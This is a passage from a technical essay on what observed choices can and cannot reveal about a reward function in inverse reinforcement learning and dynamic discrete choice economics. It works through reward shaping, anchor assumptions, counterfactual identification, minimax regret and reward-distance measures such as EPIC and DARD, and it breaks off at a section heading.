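A policy that chooses L with probability p is worth 9p under both rewards. The rewards differ by shaping with h(x) = 10 and h = 0 everywhere else, which adds 0.9 × 10 to the reward for L and subtracts 10 from the reward at x. If σ is 1, people with either reward choose R about once in 8,100 times, so no amount of data will distinguish the two rewards.

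Now suppose the place reward is the true one and someone swaps the destinations, so that L leads to y and R leads to x.

| Action | Destination | Value under the place reward | Value under the action reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, before the swap | x | 9 | 9 |
| R, before the swap | y | 0 | 0 |
| L, after the swap | y | 0 | 9 |
| R, after the swap | x | 9 | 0 |

A system using the action reward still picks L. Its regret is 9, the maximum possible, even though its reward fitted unlimited data perfectly. A route planner would make the same mistake if it had learned a reward for taking the left fork rather than for reaching the hospital, and the city then rebuilt the junction so that the left fork no longer led there.

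Ng, Harada and Russell defined their bonus on full transitions, as γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the state the person actually reaches. With h(x) = 10, the bonus is 9 for arriving at x by any action. After the swap, R leads to x and receives the bonus, so a system using this version picks correctly. The formula for r_h instead averages the bonus over the destinations each action had under the old transition law, so L keeps the 9 even though it no longer leads to x. Shaping on full transitions leaves the best policy unchanged under every transition law, but the averaged version does so only under the law used for the averaging.

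The learner cannot tell which version it has. L led to x every time, so rewarding L and rewarding arrival at x through L fit the data equally well. Defining the reward on full transitions adds another ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that behavior can determine only the average reward over an action's destinations. If an action leads to two places equally often, a reward of 5 at each fits as well as 10 at one and 0 at the other. For a transition that never happened, such as L leading to y, any reward fits.

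As a result, wherever the new transition law differs from the old one, equivalent rewards can have any average. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this holds however close the two laws are. Measured in the new environment, rewards that fit the same behavior can be as far apart as any two rewards can. For example, suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability, and gives a reward of a million at one and minus a million at the other. Its average reward is zero, but if the odds shift to 51 and 49, the average becomes 20,000. In practice, few learning methods would choose such a reward over a simpler one that fits equally well, but the theorem shows that this choice comes from the method and not from the data.

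### Assuming part of the answer

Economists often fill in the missing numbers by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. The anchor is often doing nothing, since a firm that stays out of a market makes no profit there. Rawat and Rust describe Lee and colleagues' (2026) study of serialized fiction, in which the anchor is to stop reading, with a reward of zero.

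Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020), in *Deep PQR*, work out how to recover the rest. Call the anchor action a₀. Since V(s) = Q(s, a₀) − σ log P(a₀ | s), its action value satisfies

Q(s, a₀) = r(s, a₀) + γ E[ Q(s′, a₀) − σ log P(a₀ | s′) | s, a₀ ].

Q(·, a₀) is the only unknown in this equation, which has one solution. The log ratios then give the values of the other actions, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves their rewards. Geng and colleagues prove that this procedure returns the true reward when the anchor is right and the learner has the true transition law and people's true choice probabilities.

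The model fits just as well if the anchor is wrong. Only one action is available at x, so it must be the anchor there. An economist who assumes that this action and R both have zero reward will recover the action reward exactly, with all its consequences after the swap.

A small error in an anchor can also cause larger errors in the estimated rewards. Suppose each firm owns either one factory or none, and an economist assumes that doing nothing always costs zero, when an idle factory actually costs 1 a year in upkeep. With γ = 0.9 and factories that last forever, the missing upkeep has a present value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The estimates therefore make selling a factory look 10 more profitable than it is. They make building one look only 9 more expensive, because the firm doesn't own it until the following year. These errors cancel in the firm's observed decisions. They stop canceling if factories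 start to wear out, since a firm whose factory wears out pays the inflated building cost without collecting the inflated sale price. An anchor that is wrong by the same amount in every state is harmless in a problem that never ends, because it only adds a constant to the reward.

Researchers can sometimes measure an anchor instead of assuming it. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the average reward in each state under some reference policy is enough, so the learner doesn't need the reward of any single action. A company could estimate these averages by recording the rewards of people who follow the policy. This works well where rewards can be measured, but researchers often turn to choice data because they can't measure rewards.

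The other common assumption is a parametric form, such as a weighted sum of a few features. In the example, the data give one equation, and the features decide what it means:

| Features in the model | Equation | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| being at x | 0.9w = 9 | 10 at x |
| choosing L | w = 9 | 9 for L |
| both | w_L + 0.9w_x = 9 | any point on a line |

All three models fit the data perfectly. The first is right and the second fails after the swap, while the third shows that the data cannot determine the reward. Adding features makes a model better reflect this uncertainty but also makes its reward harder to identify, which gives researchers an incentive to leave features out. Many machine learning methods assume that rewards depend only on the state, which rules out the action reward. Rawat and Rust object that this assumption is rarely true in economics, where people often pay for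 the action itself.

### Watching people in two environments

A learner doesn't need these assumptions if it observes choices made with the same preferences under two transition laws. In the example, a choice between L and R depends on the reward only through u, the extra reward for choosing L over R, and d, the extra reward at x over y. Before the swap, the log ratio of choices gives u + 0.9d = 9. After the swap, people mostly choose R, and the log ratio gives u − 0.9d = −9. Adding the equations gives u = 0, so d = 10.

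Cao and colleagues prove a general version, in which two sufficiently different environments identify the reward up to a constant. Each environment gives the learner a formula for the reward with its own unknown value function, and the two formulas must agree:

σ log P₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[V₁(s′)] = σ log P₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[V₂(s′)].

The environments differ enough to identify the reward up to a constant if these equations determine V₁ and V₂ up to constants. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this in terms of shaping, where identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can change the true reward in the same way, and this change is more than adding a constant.

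This condition is hard to check directly, and Cao and colleagues did not check it in their experiments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a test on a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. With n states, the two value functions contain 2n unknowns. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, so that the equations fix all but one of the unknowns. The last one stays free because adding a constant to the reward never changes behavior. With three environments, the required rank is 3n − 1.

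The transition law can even stay the same if people differ in patience. Under the place reward, the log ratio in the example is 9 for people with a discount factor of 0.9 and 5 for people with a discount factor of 0.5. Under the action reward it is 9 for both groups. It is hard to find two groups who want the same things, differ in patience, and have discount factors that the researcher already knows. Changing the transition law raises a similar problem. Unless an experimenter can move the same people from one environment to the other, the researcher has to assume that different people, or the same people years apart, have the same reward.

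Some rewards can't be identified from choices, however many environments we observe. Suppose everyone gets 5 extra reward on sunny days, whatever they do. Nobody can change the weather, so the bonus adds the same amount to every policy and doesn't affect choices in any climate. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identified when some part of the state evolves by itself like this. Parameter error can then be arbitrarily large without causing regret, at least while the system can't affect the weather people get either. A system that advises people on where to live can affect it, so it would need to know about the bonus.

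A system often doesn't need the reward to be fully identified. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which a reward fitted to two environments leads to the best policy in a third, even if the data don't determine the whole reward. Rawat and Rust summarize the condition as linearly independent transition laws, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others.

Conditions like these are either met or not, and two environments can meet them while being almost the same. Suppose that in the second environment L still leads to x 99% of the time and to y otherwise, while R does the reverse. The log ratio falls from 9 to 8.82, and the learner can calculate d = (9 − 8.82)/0.018 = 10. With unlimited data, this identifies d as well as a full swap would. But if sampling error makes the gap between the two log ratios 0.08 instead of 0.18, the learner gets d ≈ 4.4 and u ≈ 5. After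 a full swap, it would then value L at 5 and R at 4, pick L, and lose all the available reward. If the learner had observed the full swap instead of the near-copy, the same sampling error would have moved its estimate of d by less than 0.06. The near-copy changes the log ratio only about a hundredth as much as the full swap does, so the learner needs roughly ten thousand times as many choices for the same precision.

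In 2024, Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour objected that the rank condition guarantees a transferable reward if the learner knows people's policies exactly, but not if it has only a finite set of demonstrations. They propose measuring how much the transition laws differ, using the angles between the sets of shaping terms that each law allows. Rolland and colleagues warn that rank is also very sensitive to small errors in estimated transition laws, so two identical environments can pass the rank test just because the learner estimated them imperfectly.

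*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) examines how much data on American Airlines and Southwest could reveal about Southwest's effect on American's payoffs, without estimating the effect itself. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters, so the data rarely showed how American behaved without it. Some of the payoff differences that depend on Southwest passed the rank test, but with such weak variation, even the best-measured of these had an interval 52.7 units wide, on a scale where the observed behavior spanned only 8.9. Narrowing the interval to that span would take about 35 times as much information.

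### What other kinds of data leave open

The data so far have been softmax choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what several other kinds of data cannot determine about the reward in a single environment, assuming unlimited observations and a correct choice model. Here, a trajectory is a complete record of states and actions from the start, and a fragment is any piece of one.

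| Data | What stays undetermined | Separates the place and action rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behavior | everything except which actions are best in each state | no |
| Softmax behavior | shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its destinations | no |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards that no trajectory can reach | no |
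| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | at least the scale, and in some environments almost everything but the order | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | only the rewards of impossible transitions | yes |

Optimal behavior leaves more uncertainty about the reward than most of the other kinds of behavior in the table. People who always take E when A, B and D are also available reveal nothing about how they would rank the other three. That ranking matters only if the system sometimes can't take E and needs to know the next best option. Softmax behavior reveals the ranking because people sometimes choose worse options, and how often they choose each one shows how much worse it is. All the rewards that fit softmax data rank every policy in the original environment in the same order.

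Noise helps with comparisons for the same reason. If a person prefers one fragment to another 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 implies that the difference in reward is 1. Someone who never makes mistakes reveals only the order, which isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10 to one person and 0, 9 and 10 to another. Both people rank the outcomes the same way, but only the first should prefer an even gamble between the best and worst to the middle outcome. This advantage depends heavily on the noise having the assumed form. If people make mistakes for some other reason, such as boredom, the frequencies don't measure differences in reward.

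Comparisons of fragments seem to be by far the best data, provided people judge each fragment only by what happens in it. The learner can show people a single step, such as choosing L, and ask whether it is better than nothing. They will be indifferent under the place reward but clearly prefer the step under the action reward. However, someone who watches a clip of a car turning toward the hospital may well approve because of where the car is going. The learner will then credit the turn with value that belongs to the hospital, which is how the action reward arose.

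Combining kinds of data can help when they leave different aspects of the reward undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that most kinds are ambiguous in similar ways within one environment, so data from a second environment may help more than a second kind of data.

### Patience, beliefs and mistakes

So far, the learner has been told how patient people are and what they expect their actions to do, but usually it has to guess. In the example, the choices fix only the product of the discount factor and the reward at x, which is 9. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers a reward of 10, and one that assumes 0.5 infers 18. They disagree about the value of x when it is two steps away. The first learner values it at 8.1 and passes up an immediate reward of 6 to get there, while the second values it at 4.5 and takes the 6.

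Mistaken beliefs can do more damage. Suppose the people in the data mixed up the two destinations and chose L because they thought it led to y. Their true reward is then 10 at y. A learner that assumes their beliefs were correct will assign the 10 to x, and a system using that reward will keep taking them to the wrong place. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual transition probabilities. This makes the beliefs measurable, but it is a strong assumption about anyone new to a situation.

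Some studies relax one of these assumptions by strengthening another. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) that estimates what professional tennis players believe about their chances when they serve in different directions. This is possible because there is little doubt about the reward, which is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 that choices can identify the discount factor if beliefs are correct and the reward satisfies certain restrictions. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor or transition law is even slightly wrong, the reward it learns is not guaranteed to lead to the right policy, although the size of the loss is a separate question.

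*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, describes behavior as the joint product of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions, mistakes included. With a suitable planner, any reward can produce any behavior. A person who always goes to x may want to be there and plan well, want to avoid x and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and go there out of habit. Swapping the destinations does not distinguish these explanations, because all three predict that the person will switch to R. A second environment separates rewards from transition laws only when the learner already knows the planner.

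The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior is not enough to identify their reward. Any explanation, including the true one, can be written as a computer program that calculates what the person will do in any situation. A few more lines turn that program into a different explanation, in which the reward is 1 for doing whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. This degenerate explanation is therefore at most slightly more complicated than the simplest one possible. The same is true of the opposite explanation, in which the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst action. The log-probability reward is similar to the first degenerate explanation.

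These explanations fit the same data but lead to very different systems. A system that assumes whatever people do is right will copy their mistakes, while one that assumes they always choose the worst action will do the opposite of what they do. To help people get what they want but repeatedly fail to get, a system needs a way to distinguish what they want from their mistakes.

One reply is that researchers can combine data on behavior with assumptions about how people err. They can study errors in tasks where the reward is known, such as tennis, and assume that people err in similar ways elsewhere. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested methods in 2019 that learn the planner and the reward in separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate. The approach also depends on errors carrying over between tasks, which seems doubtful for tasks as different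 as serving in tennis and saving for retirement.

Another reply is that people infer one another's wants all the time, and do it fairly well, because they share assumptions, such as that hardly anyone plans as badly as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions would solve the problem. They claim that the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behavior, which seems right. Even asking people what they want requires an assumption, because an answer is also behavior, and a person who always acts against their own wishes would give the wrong one. The learner has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, which is still much safer than assuming they follow the softmax formula.

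## Predictions that hold even when the reward is not identified

Observed choices leave one number per state undetermined, but many predictions do not depend on those numbers. In the example where L leads to x, the place reward (10 at x) and the action reward (9 for choosing L) fit the data equally well. Suppose the government offers a bonus of b for choosing R. Under both rewards, L is worth 9 and R is worth b, so most people choose R once b exceeds 9. With σ = 1 and a bonus of 8, 27% of people choose R under either reward.

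Suppose the government instead halves whatever people receive at x and pays them 6 for choosing R. Under the place reward, L is worth only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so most people choose R. Under the action reward, there is nothing at x to halve, so L is still worth 9 and most people choose L. If the place reward is the true one, a system using the action reward will pick L and lose 6 − 4.5 = 1.5.

Both questions are counterfactuals because they ask what would happen under payoffs, options or a transition law different from those in the data. A counterfactual is identified if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows when this happens, which makes Marschak's maxim precise for this kind of model.

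### Which counterfactuals are identified

The place and action rewards differ by shaping terms of 9 more for L and 10 less at x. These cancel because the 10 is worth 9 after discounting. A counterfactual is identified if such terms still cancel after the change it describes.

A bonus for R leaves the 9 at L and the −10 at x unchanged, so they still cancel after discounting. Halving every reward turns them into 4.5 and −5, which also cancel. Halving only the payoff at x turns them into 9 and −5, which leaves a disagreement of 4.5 about the value of L. Swapping the destinations changes neither number, but people now reach x through R, so L gains 9 and R loses 9.

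To write this in symbols, let r_a be the list of rewards for action a in every state, and F_a the matrix of transition probabilities under a. Shaping with a function h adds −(I − γF_a)h to r_a, where I is the identity matrix. Consider a counterfactual that replaces r_a with H_a r_a + g_a and F_a with F̃_a, where the researcher chooses the matrix H_a and the list g_a. The terms cancel in the new environment if, for every h, there is some h̃ such that

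H_a(I − γF_a)h = (I − γF̃_a)h̃ for every action a.

Picking any action J as a reference and eliminating h and h̃ gives the condition that Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove to be necessary and sufficient:

H_a M_a = M̃_a H_J, where M_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹

and M̃_a is the same expression with the new transition law. The fixed amounts g_a do not appear, so they can never cause a problem. The choice probabilities do not appear either, so a researcher who knows the transition law can check the condition before looking at a single choice.

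| Change | When is behavior identified? |
|---|---|
| Adding amounts fixed in advance | always |
| Multiplying every reward by the same number | always |
| Multiplying rewards by different numbers | only if all actions in a state share a factor and the transition law meets further conditions |
| Giving one group all of another group's rewards | if both groups face the same transition law, and rarely otherwise |
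| Changing the transition law | only if every M_a stays the same |
| Removing an action | always, if the states and other transitions stay the same |
| Adding an action | only if its rewards and transitions are suitable combinations of existing ones |

A grant of $1,000 toward opening a shop is an additive change fixed in advance, but 10% off the cost of opening is not, unless someone has measured that cost. The only changes to payoffs that are identified under every transition law are those in the first two rows and adding the same amount to every reward.

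The swap fails the strict condition for a new transition law, but that condition is much easier to meet when the researcher can assume a form for the reward. Many economic models include a variable such as demand, which the firm's actions don't affect and whose effect on profits economists can estimate separately. The firm's response to a change in how demand moves is then identified, even if its fixed costs are not. This result covers most published studies of changes in market volatility, provided their assumed form is correct.

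Identifying welfare takes more than identifying behavior. If every reward doubles, the place reward and the action reward both still predict L and imply that someone at the start gains about 9. But someone already at x gains 10 under the place reward and nothing under the action reward. A sufficient extra condition for identifying the change in value is H_J = (I − γF̃_J)(I − γF_J)⁻¹. Additive changes meet it, so a researcher can predict both the response to a fixed bonus and the resulting gain without knowing the reward.

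### Entry subsidies and farmland

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market with high, medium or low demand. It pays 9 to enter and 5.5 per period in fixed costs, and receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. The discount factor is 0.95. An economist who knows the firm's operating profits and choice probabilities still has to assume something about its costs.

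Assuming a scrap value of zero gives an estimated entry cost of −0.5, as if someone paid the firm to enter. Assuming no fixed costs gives a scrap value of 120 and an entry cost of 113.5, because these estimates absorb the present value of the omitted fixed costs, 5.5/(1 − 0.95) = 110. Both sets of estimates fit the firm's behavior perfectly. The table shows the probability that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

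| Change | True costs | Scrap value assumed zero | Fixed costs assumed zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Each demand level equally likely next period | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Entry cost replaced by that of a second market | 91.4% | 81.7% | 100.0% |

The true entry cost is 9, so a subsidy of 0.9 equals a 10% cut. The two estimated models have entry costs of −0.5 and 113.5. A 10% cut is a small tax in the first model and more than twelve times the real subsidy in the second. The cut actually raises the firm's value by 5.5, but the models predict changes of −0.3 and 89.8. An economist with badly wrong cost estimates can still forecast the effect perfectly by entering the subsidy as an amount instead of a percentage.

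The same contrast appears in data on American farmland. Each year the owner of a field decides whether to plant crops, and switching between uses is costly. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated these costs in two ways. In one, they assumed, as Scott had in earlier work, that leaving a field out of crops has no switching cost. In the other, they dropped this assumption and used resale prices to measure what each field is worth to its owner. Using the second set of estimates, they rejected the assumption behind the first.

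Both methods gave a long-run elasticity of 0.57, so a lasting 10% rise in crop returns increases cropland by roughly 5.7%. The methods had to agree because the change affects only an identified part of the reward. In the other counterfactual, which imitated a fertilizer tax, farmers who replanted paid a tenth of what a fallow year would have saved them. The first method predicted a 32% increase in cropland and the second a 16% decrease.

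The first method implies that replanting costs $722 an acre straight after a crop and $2,584 after a fallow year. Fallowing then appears to raise the cost of replanting, which turns the tax into a subsidy. With resale prices, the costs are $1,229 and $1,119, so fallowing saves $110. That is more plausible, but the 95% intervals are about $1,900 and $3,700 wide, respectively. I would trust the finding that the methods disagree more than the 16% figure.

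### Bounds when there is no single answer

An unidentified counterfactual can still have a narrow range of possible answers. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, compute this range by searching over rewards. If θ(r) is the outcome of interest under reward r, the bounds are

lowest = min θ(r) and highest = max θ(r),

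where r ranges over every reward that fits the data and satisfies some weak assumptions, such as that costs are not negative. For each candidate, the search also has to work out how people would behave after the change. Standard optimization software can usually do this, even with many states. When θ is a single number that varies continuously with the reward and behavior, its possible values have no gaps between them, so the two endpoints are enough.

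In the example, let u be the reward for choosing L and d the reward at x, with no other rewards. We know from the data that u + 0.9d = 9, so if neither reward is negative, d lies between 0 and 10. After the government halves the payoff at x, L is worth u + 0.45d = 9 − 0.45d, which lies between 4.5 and 9. Since R is worth 6, between 18% and 95% of people choose L, which is too wide a range to be useful. If we also know that u is at most 2, then L is worth at most 5.5 and at most 38% of people choose it, so R is the better choice even though we still don't know u and d exactly.

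In Kalouptsidi and colleagues' simulation of the entry problem, cutting entry costs by 20% lowers the long-run probability that the firm is in the market by 6.4 percentage points, because cheaper re-entry also encourages the firm to leave. Their weakest assumptions imply a fall of between 0 and 12.4 points. Adding some restrictions, mainly that entering costs more than the firm earns in its first period, narrows the range to between 3.4 and 12.4 points, which establishes that the probability falls. These restrictions also rule out a scrap value of zero, the usual assumption in such models.

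They then revisit a 2007 study by Das, Roberts and Tybout of export subsidies in Colombia, using records of 64 knitting mills from 1981 to 1991. The original study assumed that scrap values were zero and that costs did not vary with market conditions. It found that subsidizing export revenue generated the most exports per peso, followed by subsidizing fixed costs and then entry costs. The table gives the estimated bounds on export revenue per peso of subsidy.

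| Subsidy | Weakest assumptions | With limits on profits and entry costs | With constant scrap value as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export revenue | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Fixed costs | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 |
| Entry costs | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The revenue subsidy has a single value because it changes payoffs by known amounts. The original ranking holds in the last column, where the scrap value is unknown but assumed not to vary with market conditions. Without this assumption, the ranges for the other two subsidies overlap, so Kalouptsidi and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends on that assumption.

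Sampling error is a bigger problem by that stage. The 90% confidence interval for the entry subsidy in the last column runs from 5.0 to 13.6, about eighteen times the width of the bounds. It overlaps the interval for the fixed-cost subsidy, 11.0 to 13.7. Data from more mills might help separate these two subsidies, but more theory would do little.

A government choosing between two subsidies should bound the difference between them, because the same subsidy can come out ahead under every reward even when their ranges overlap. For example, one reward might put both subsidies near the top of their ranges and another might put both near the bottom.

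### Estimating differences between policies

Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every equivalent reward, as long as the transition law and discount factor stay the same. This difference therefore needs no bounds. For such comparisons, the logarithm of the choice probability can replace the true reward.

Suppose the train line closes, and a commuter who took the train on 90% of days now has to drive every day. The log-probability rewards are −0.105 for the train and −2.303 for the car, so the average reward falls from −0.325 to −2.303, a loss of about 1.98. Any other reward values that fit the same choices give the same loss. This figure leaves out any unobserved reasons the commuter had for driving on some days and not others. In the economists' version of softmax choice, these reasons are part of welfare, and including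 them raises the loss to about 2.3.

The method also works when choices affect the future, and when people adjust all their later choices to a smaller set of options. It fails after the swap because the log-probability reward is almost zero for L and about −9 for R, so maximizing it still leads to the wrong choice, L, as it does with the action reward.

Estimating these differences takes care because flexible machine learning methods smooth their estimates of choice probabilities, which biases the policy values. Van der Laan and colleagues start with the value implied by the estimated probabilities and transition law, then add a correction. For each observed choice, the correction compares a weight on the action the person took with the average weight predicted by the estimated probabilities. If the model overstates how often people choose some action, the average of these comparisons reflects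 the error. A similar term corrects for errors in the estimated transition law.

After the correction, the bias depends mostly on products and squares of estimation errors, so two errors of 10% contribute on the order of 1%. Under suitable conditions, the correction gives valid confidence intervals that shrink with the square root of the sample size, without assuming a form for the reward. One condition is that no action is too rare. In the example, people choose R so rarely that 1,000 observations would most likely include no choice of R, and any estimate of the logarithm of its probability would be a guess.

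### Moving a reward to a new environment

Predictions under a new transition law usually require an assumption that picks out one of the equivalent rewards, such as an anchor action. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take this assumption as given and study how estimation errors carry over from the old environment to the new one.

The obvious method first estimates the reward from demonstrations, then treats it as known while solving for the best policy in the new environment. Hao and colleagues prove that the resulting values contain three main errors: one from estimating the old environment's transition law, one from estimating the new environment's, and one from any failure to fit the reward equation exactly in the first stage. If the learner solves both stages together, small errors of the last kind no longer matter to a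 first approximation, but the other two errors remain.

They also bound regret by a constant times the error in the estimated values. The constant is larger when future rewards count for more, when the best policy is less random, and when the data rarely cover the situations that policy leads to. With finite sets of candidate functions, the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. Regret here is measured under the reward that the anchor selects, so if the anchor is wrong, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

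The experiments used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. With 2,500 demonstration episodes, solving the stages together cut the mean squared error in state values by 92% compared with the two-stage method, but reduced regret only from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant that started from the two-stage solution and then corrected it also had a regret of 0.168, slightly lower than the two-stage method's, even though its squared reward error was more than three times as large (18.6 against 5.6). The error arose because it used a wrong estimate for the value of giving no treatment, the anchor, which shifted the estimated rewards of the other treatments.

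### Choosing when several rewards fit

A planner may have to act before an anchor or a second environment is available. Suppose the planner must assign people to L or R after the government halves the payoff at x and pays 6 for R, and either the place reward or the action reward could be true. L is worth 4.5 under the place reward and 9 under the action reward, while R is worth 6 under both.

One cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, which is R. Another is minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 and Manski applies to planners who choose treatments for a population without knowing all of their effects. The planner calculates the regret of each choice under each possible reward, then picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

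| Choice | Regret if the place reward is true | Regret if the action reward is true | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| L for everyone | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| R for everyone | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| L for two thirds, R for one third | 1 | 1 | 1 |

L could be better than R by as much as 3 or worse by as much as 1.5. If everyone must get the same option, minimax regret selects L, because choosing L could forgo at most 1.5, while choosing R could forgo 3. If the planner can divide people between the options, the minimax regret split sends 3/(3 + 1.5) = 2/3 of them to L. Rewards that divide the credit between L and x give differences between these two extremes, so including them would not change the answer.

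Manski finds that when either of two treatments could be better, dividing the population between them is often the minimax-regret choice. Dividing people this way limits the damage from being wrong, and if the planner can measure outcomes, it also shows which treatment works better. A system making a single decision for one person can only randomize, which has the same expected regret but provides much less information.

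The alternative is to give each reward a probability and choose the option with the highest average value. If the place reward has probability p, L is worth 9 − 4.5p on average, so R is better when p is above 2/3. This method uses everything the planner believes, whereas minimax regret gives a far-fetched reward as much influence as a likely one. Anyone using minimax regret therefore has to decide which rewards are plausible enough to include, which is itself a rough judgment of probability.

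Adding a third option can also change how two options rank under minimax regret. Suppose a new action takes people to x and keeps them there for three steps. With the payoff at x halved to 5 per step, the new action is worth about 12.2 under the place reward and nothing under the action reward. The largest regrets become 7.7 for L, 6.2 for R and 9 for the new action. If everyone must get the same option, the planner switches from L to R, even though neither has changed and nobody takes the new action. Averaging never changes the ranking this way, because an option's average value does not depend on what else is available.

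Averaging requires a choice of p, and data from the original environment cannot correct a poor one. Equivalent rewards predict the same data, so these observations never change their relative probabilities. Two planners who start with p = 0.6 and p = 0.7 will still disagree about R after a million observations. Minimax regret does not require a value for p.

I think averaging is better when people know something about the reward that the choices don't show. Hardly anyone cares about taking the left fork for its own sake, so a route planner has good reason to set p well above 2/3 and choose R. Minimax regret makes more sense when nobody can defend one probability over another and the planner can divide the population, as when a health service chooses between two treatments.

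## Distances between rewards that bound regret

A learned reward can be tested by optimizing it and scoring the resulting behavior with the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this test can mislead in both directions. The score may be bad only because the training algorithm optimized a good reward poorly. A good score applies only to the test environment, since a reward that swaps a person's second and third choices does no harm until the first becomes unavailable.

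Researchers can instead compare the two rewards directly, without training anything, but they need a distance that is related to regret. The Euclidean distance between the raw values is unsuitable because it depends on scale. Suppose the true values of A, B and E are 3, 1 and 8. Multiplying them by 100 gives an equivalent reward that is 852 away from the original, while dividing them by 100 gives an equivalent reward that is only 0.17 away from its exact opposite.

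Better distances first remove the differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, then divide each reward by its size, and then measure how far apart the results are. The three best-known distances differ mainly in what they remove.

| Distance | Differences it ignores | Uses the transition law? | Proven link to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | none | no | none that survives rescaling |
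| EPIC | scale, shaping | no | upper bound relative to the size of the reward |
| DARD | scale, shaping | yes | none |
| STARC | scale, shaping, how an action's average reward divides among its destinations | yes | upper and lower bounds on normalized regret |

### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues named their distance EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It replaces each reward R with

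C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all independent and all from distributions that the researcher picks. Shaping with a function h adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward. It also lowers the average reward for leaving s by h(s), and since the formula subtracts that average, the two changes cancel. The average reward for leaving s′ cancels γh(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes the constants left over.

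The distance is then

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two standardized rewards over some distribution of transitions, the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores scale. D is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

EPIC doesn't use the transition law, so it also compares rewards on transitions that never happen. The place reward (10 at x) and the action reward (9 for choosing L) predict the same choices as long as L leads to x. If we add an end state with zero reward and weight every combination of state, action and next state equally, their EPIC distance is 0.78. Much of that distance comes from impossible transitions, such as R leading to x. The distance is therefore a useful warning only if someone may later swap the destinations of L and R.

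Gleave and colleagues prove that following the learned reward's best policy costs at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, measured as its root mean square over the coverage distribution. K has to be large enough that K times the coverage weight of any transition is at least the chance that either reward's best policy makes that transition at a given step. The bound holds in every environment that meets this condition, including ones nobody has seen yet. It is very loose, though. With equal weights on 10 states and 3 actions, K can be as large as 300, and at γ = 0.9 the whole multiplier can reach 48,000. It guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance does, but it gives no useful figure for a distance of 0.1. Coverage also matters in a cruder way: if the researcher's distributions give a state no weight, an error in that state's reward has no effect on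 the distance.

In 2022 Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, which brings in the transition law:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ].

Here S′ is a state that A could lead to from s, and S″ is one that A could lead to from s′. The rest of the calculation matches EPIC's. Skalse and colleagues object that the last term pairs S′ with S″ even though S″ follows s′, so the formula can still depend on the reward of an impossible transition. In their counterexample, three states form a cycle and every action leads to the next state, so the choice of action makes no difference. Two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions are still a positive distance apart. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound either.

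### STARC and its two theorems

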